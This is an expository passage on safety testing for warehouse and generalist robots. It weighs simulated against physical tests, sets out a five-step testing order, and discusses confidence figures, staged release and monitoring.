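Researchers and engineers disagree about how far to trust a pass in simulation. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues for relying heavily on tests away from the workplace, including simulation, because real-world safety testing is dangerous, slow and expensive. It proposes combining many imperfect tests with a few physical ones.

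The best argument for this view is that hardware tests cannot cover rare combinations of faults. If ten robots have five possible faults each, and each fault can begin at any of 20 moments, there are 450,000 scenarios with two faults. Testing them all on hardware, at ten minutes each, would take more than eight years nonstop. A hundred computers could simulate them in about eleven days, at three and a half minutes per scenario. Without simulation, one of these combinations might first occur when the fleet is operating around workers.

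Critics reply that rare cases are also where engineers are least likely to have compared the simulator with reality. If nobody has measured how two loaded vehicles brake on a wet floor while the network is failing, 450,000 simulated passes could all share the same error. Supporters can answer that engineers may measure braking and network delays separately, then simulate the combination. This works if the simulator includes how the two affect each other, which engineers can check only by testing some combinations on hardware.

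A more sceptical approach is to use simulation only to choose what to test on hardware. The safety checklist in *ETA* (2026), which presents a system for controlling robots with AI agents, comes close to this. It separates a working software connection, tests of single movements and success at a complete task on the real robot, and success in simulation does not automatically count towards any of them.

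The LeoRover tests in Gazebo give this view its strongest support. Almost half of the tests that passed in simulation failed on the physical rover, so a company could not have relied on those passes as evidence of safety. Relying on simulated failures is less risky, because engineers can rerun them on hardware and discard the false alarms.

Excluding all simulated passes leaves only hardware runs, which provide limited evidence. Sixty hardware runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 5%, and they cover few rare situations. Some simulated results also need little physical confirmation. For example, if a program waits forever for a crashed robot, engineers can find the mistake in the code and use a simulated test to show that the repair works. Requiring a real crash as well would add risk and provide little information.

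The disagreement is easier to settle claim by claim than for a whole robot. Simulation results deserve considerable weight for claims about messages and decisions if the test runs the real software with realistic timing. They deserve much less weight for claims about stopping distance, contact force and what sensors detect, because these depend on physical details that simulators often get wrong. Even for messages and decisions, a pass in simulation covers only the scenarios and timings that the engineers tried.

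### An order of work

Supporters and sceptics of simulation could both accept the following order, although they would draw different conclusions from a clean result.

1. **Simulate widely.** Write down the safety claim and the pass-or-fail rule first, then test normal traffic, single faults and faults that affect every robot at once. Use a search program to look for rare failures, and keep its results separate from any estimate of a failure rate.
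2. **Pair a sample with hardware.** Choose scenarios at random from both the simulated failures and the simulated passes, and include at least two real robots. Use low speeds, soft obstacles or dummies where a collision could hurt somebody, and make the same changes in the simulation.
3. **Test physical limits.** Measure stopping distance, person detection, emergency stops and message delays under the worst permitted conditions.
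4. **Release in stages and monitor.** Start with few robots, low speeds and trained staff, and record near misses and unexpected stops as well as collisions.
5. **Repeat after changes.** Rerun the simulated tests for every new version, and repeat the physical tests that the change could affect.

Some physical tests are quick enough to run while the computers work through the scenarios. To test stopping distance, engineers could load a vehicle to its limit, fit worn tyres and make 59 emergency stops on the most slippery permitted floor. That gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of further stops under the same conditions will be no longer than the longest one measured. At three minutes per stop, the test takes about three hours. If the real vehicle needs more distance than the simulated one, the engineers can correct the simulator and rerun the scenarios before they choose the paired sample.

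Monitoring provides far more data than any test programme. A floor with 2,000 crossings a day produces 20,000 in ten days, and if none ends in a collision, the collision rate under those conditions is probably below 0.00015 per crossing. Because the people on the floor bear the risk while the company collects this evidence, monitoring should come after the other tests and begin at low speed. Ten days without a collision at 0.5 metres per second are weak evidence of safety at 1.5 metres per second, because a vehicle braking at the same rate needs nine times the distance to stop, not counting the distance it travels before it starts braking.

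Monitoring also improves the simulated tests. The experts Song and colleagues interviewed described using vehicle logs to add new situations to later tests. A warehouse company could do the same with every near miss if it records the robots' positions, software versions and message times. The ANYbotics engineers reported that converting a real incident into a simulated test by hand takes work, so it helps to record these data in a format the simulator can load.

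Which physical tests engineers need to repeat depends on what has changed. After a fix to a screen menu, the automated tests in simulation may be enough. A planner that drives closer to other vehicles needs new paired tests, even if the vehicles are the same. New tyres or a heavier load require new stopping tests, even with unchanged software. If the company adds robots, the engineers need to measure message delays again with the whole fleet running, since a network that worked for five vehicles may be too slow for fifty.
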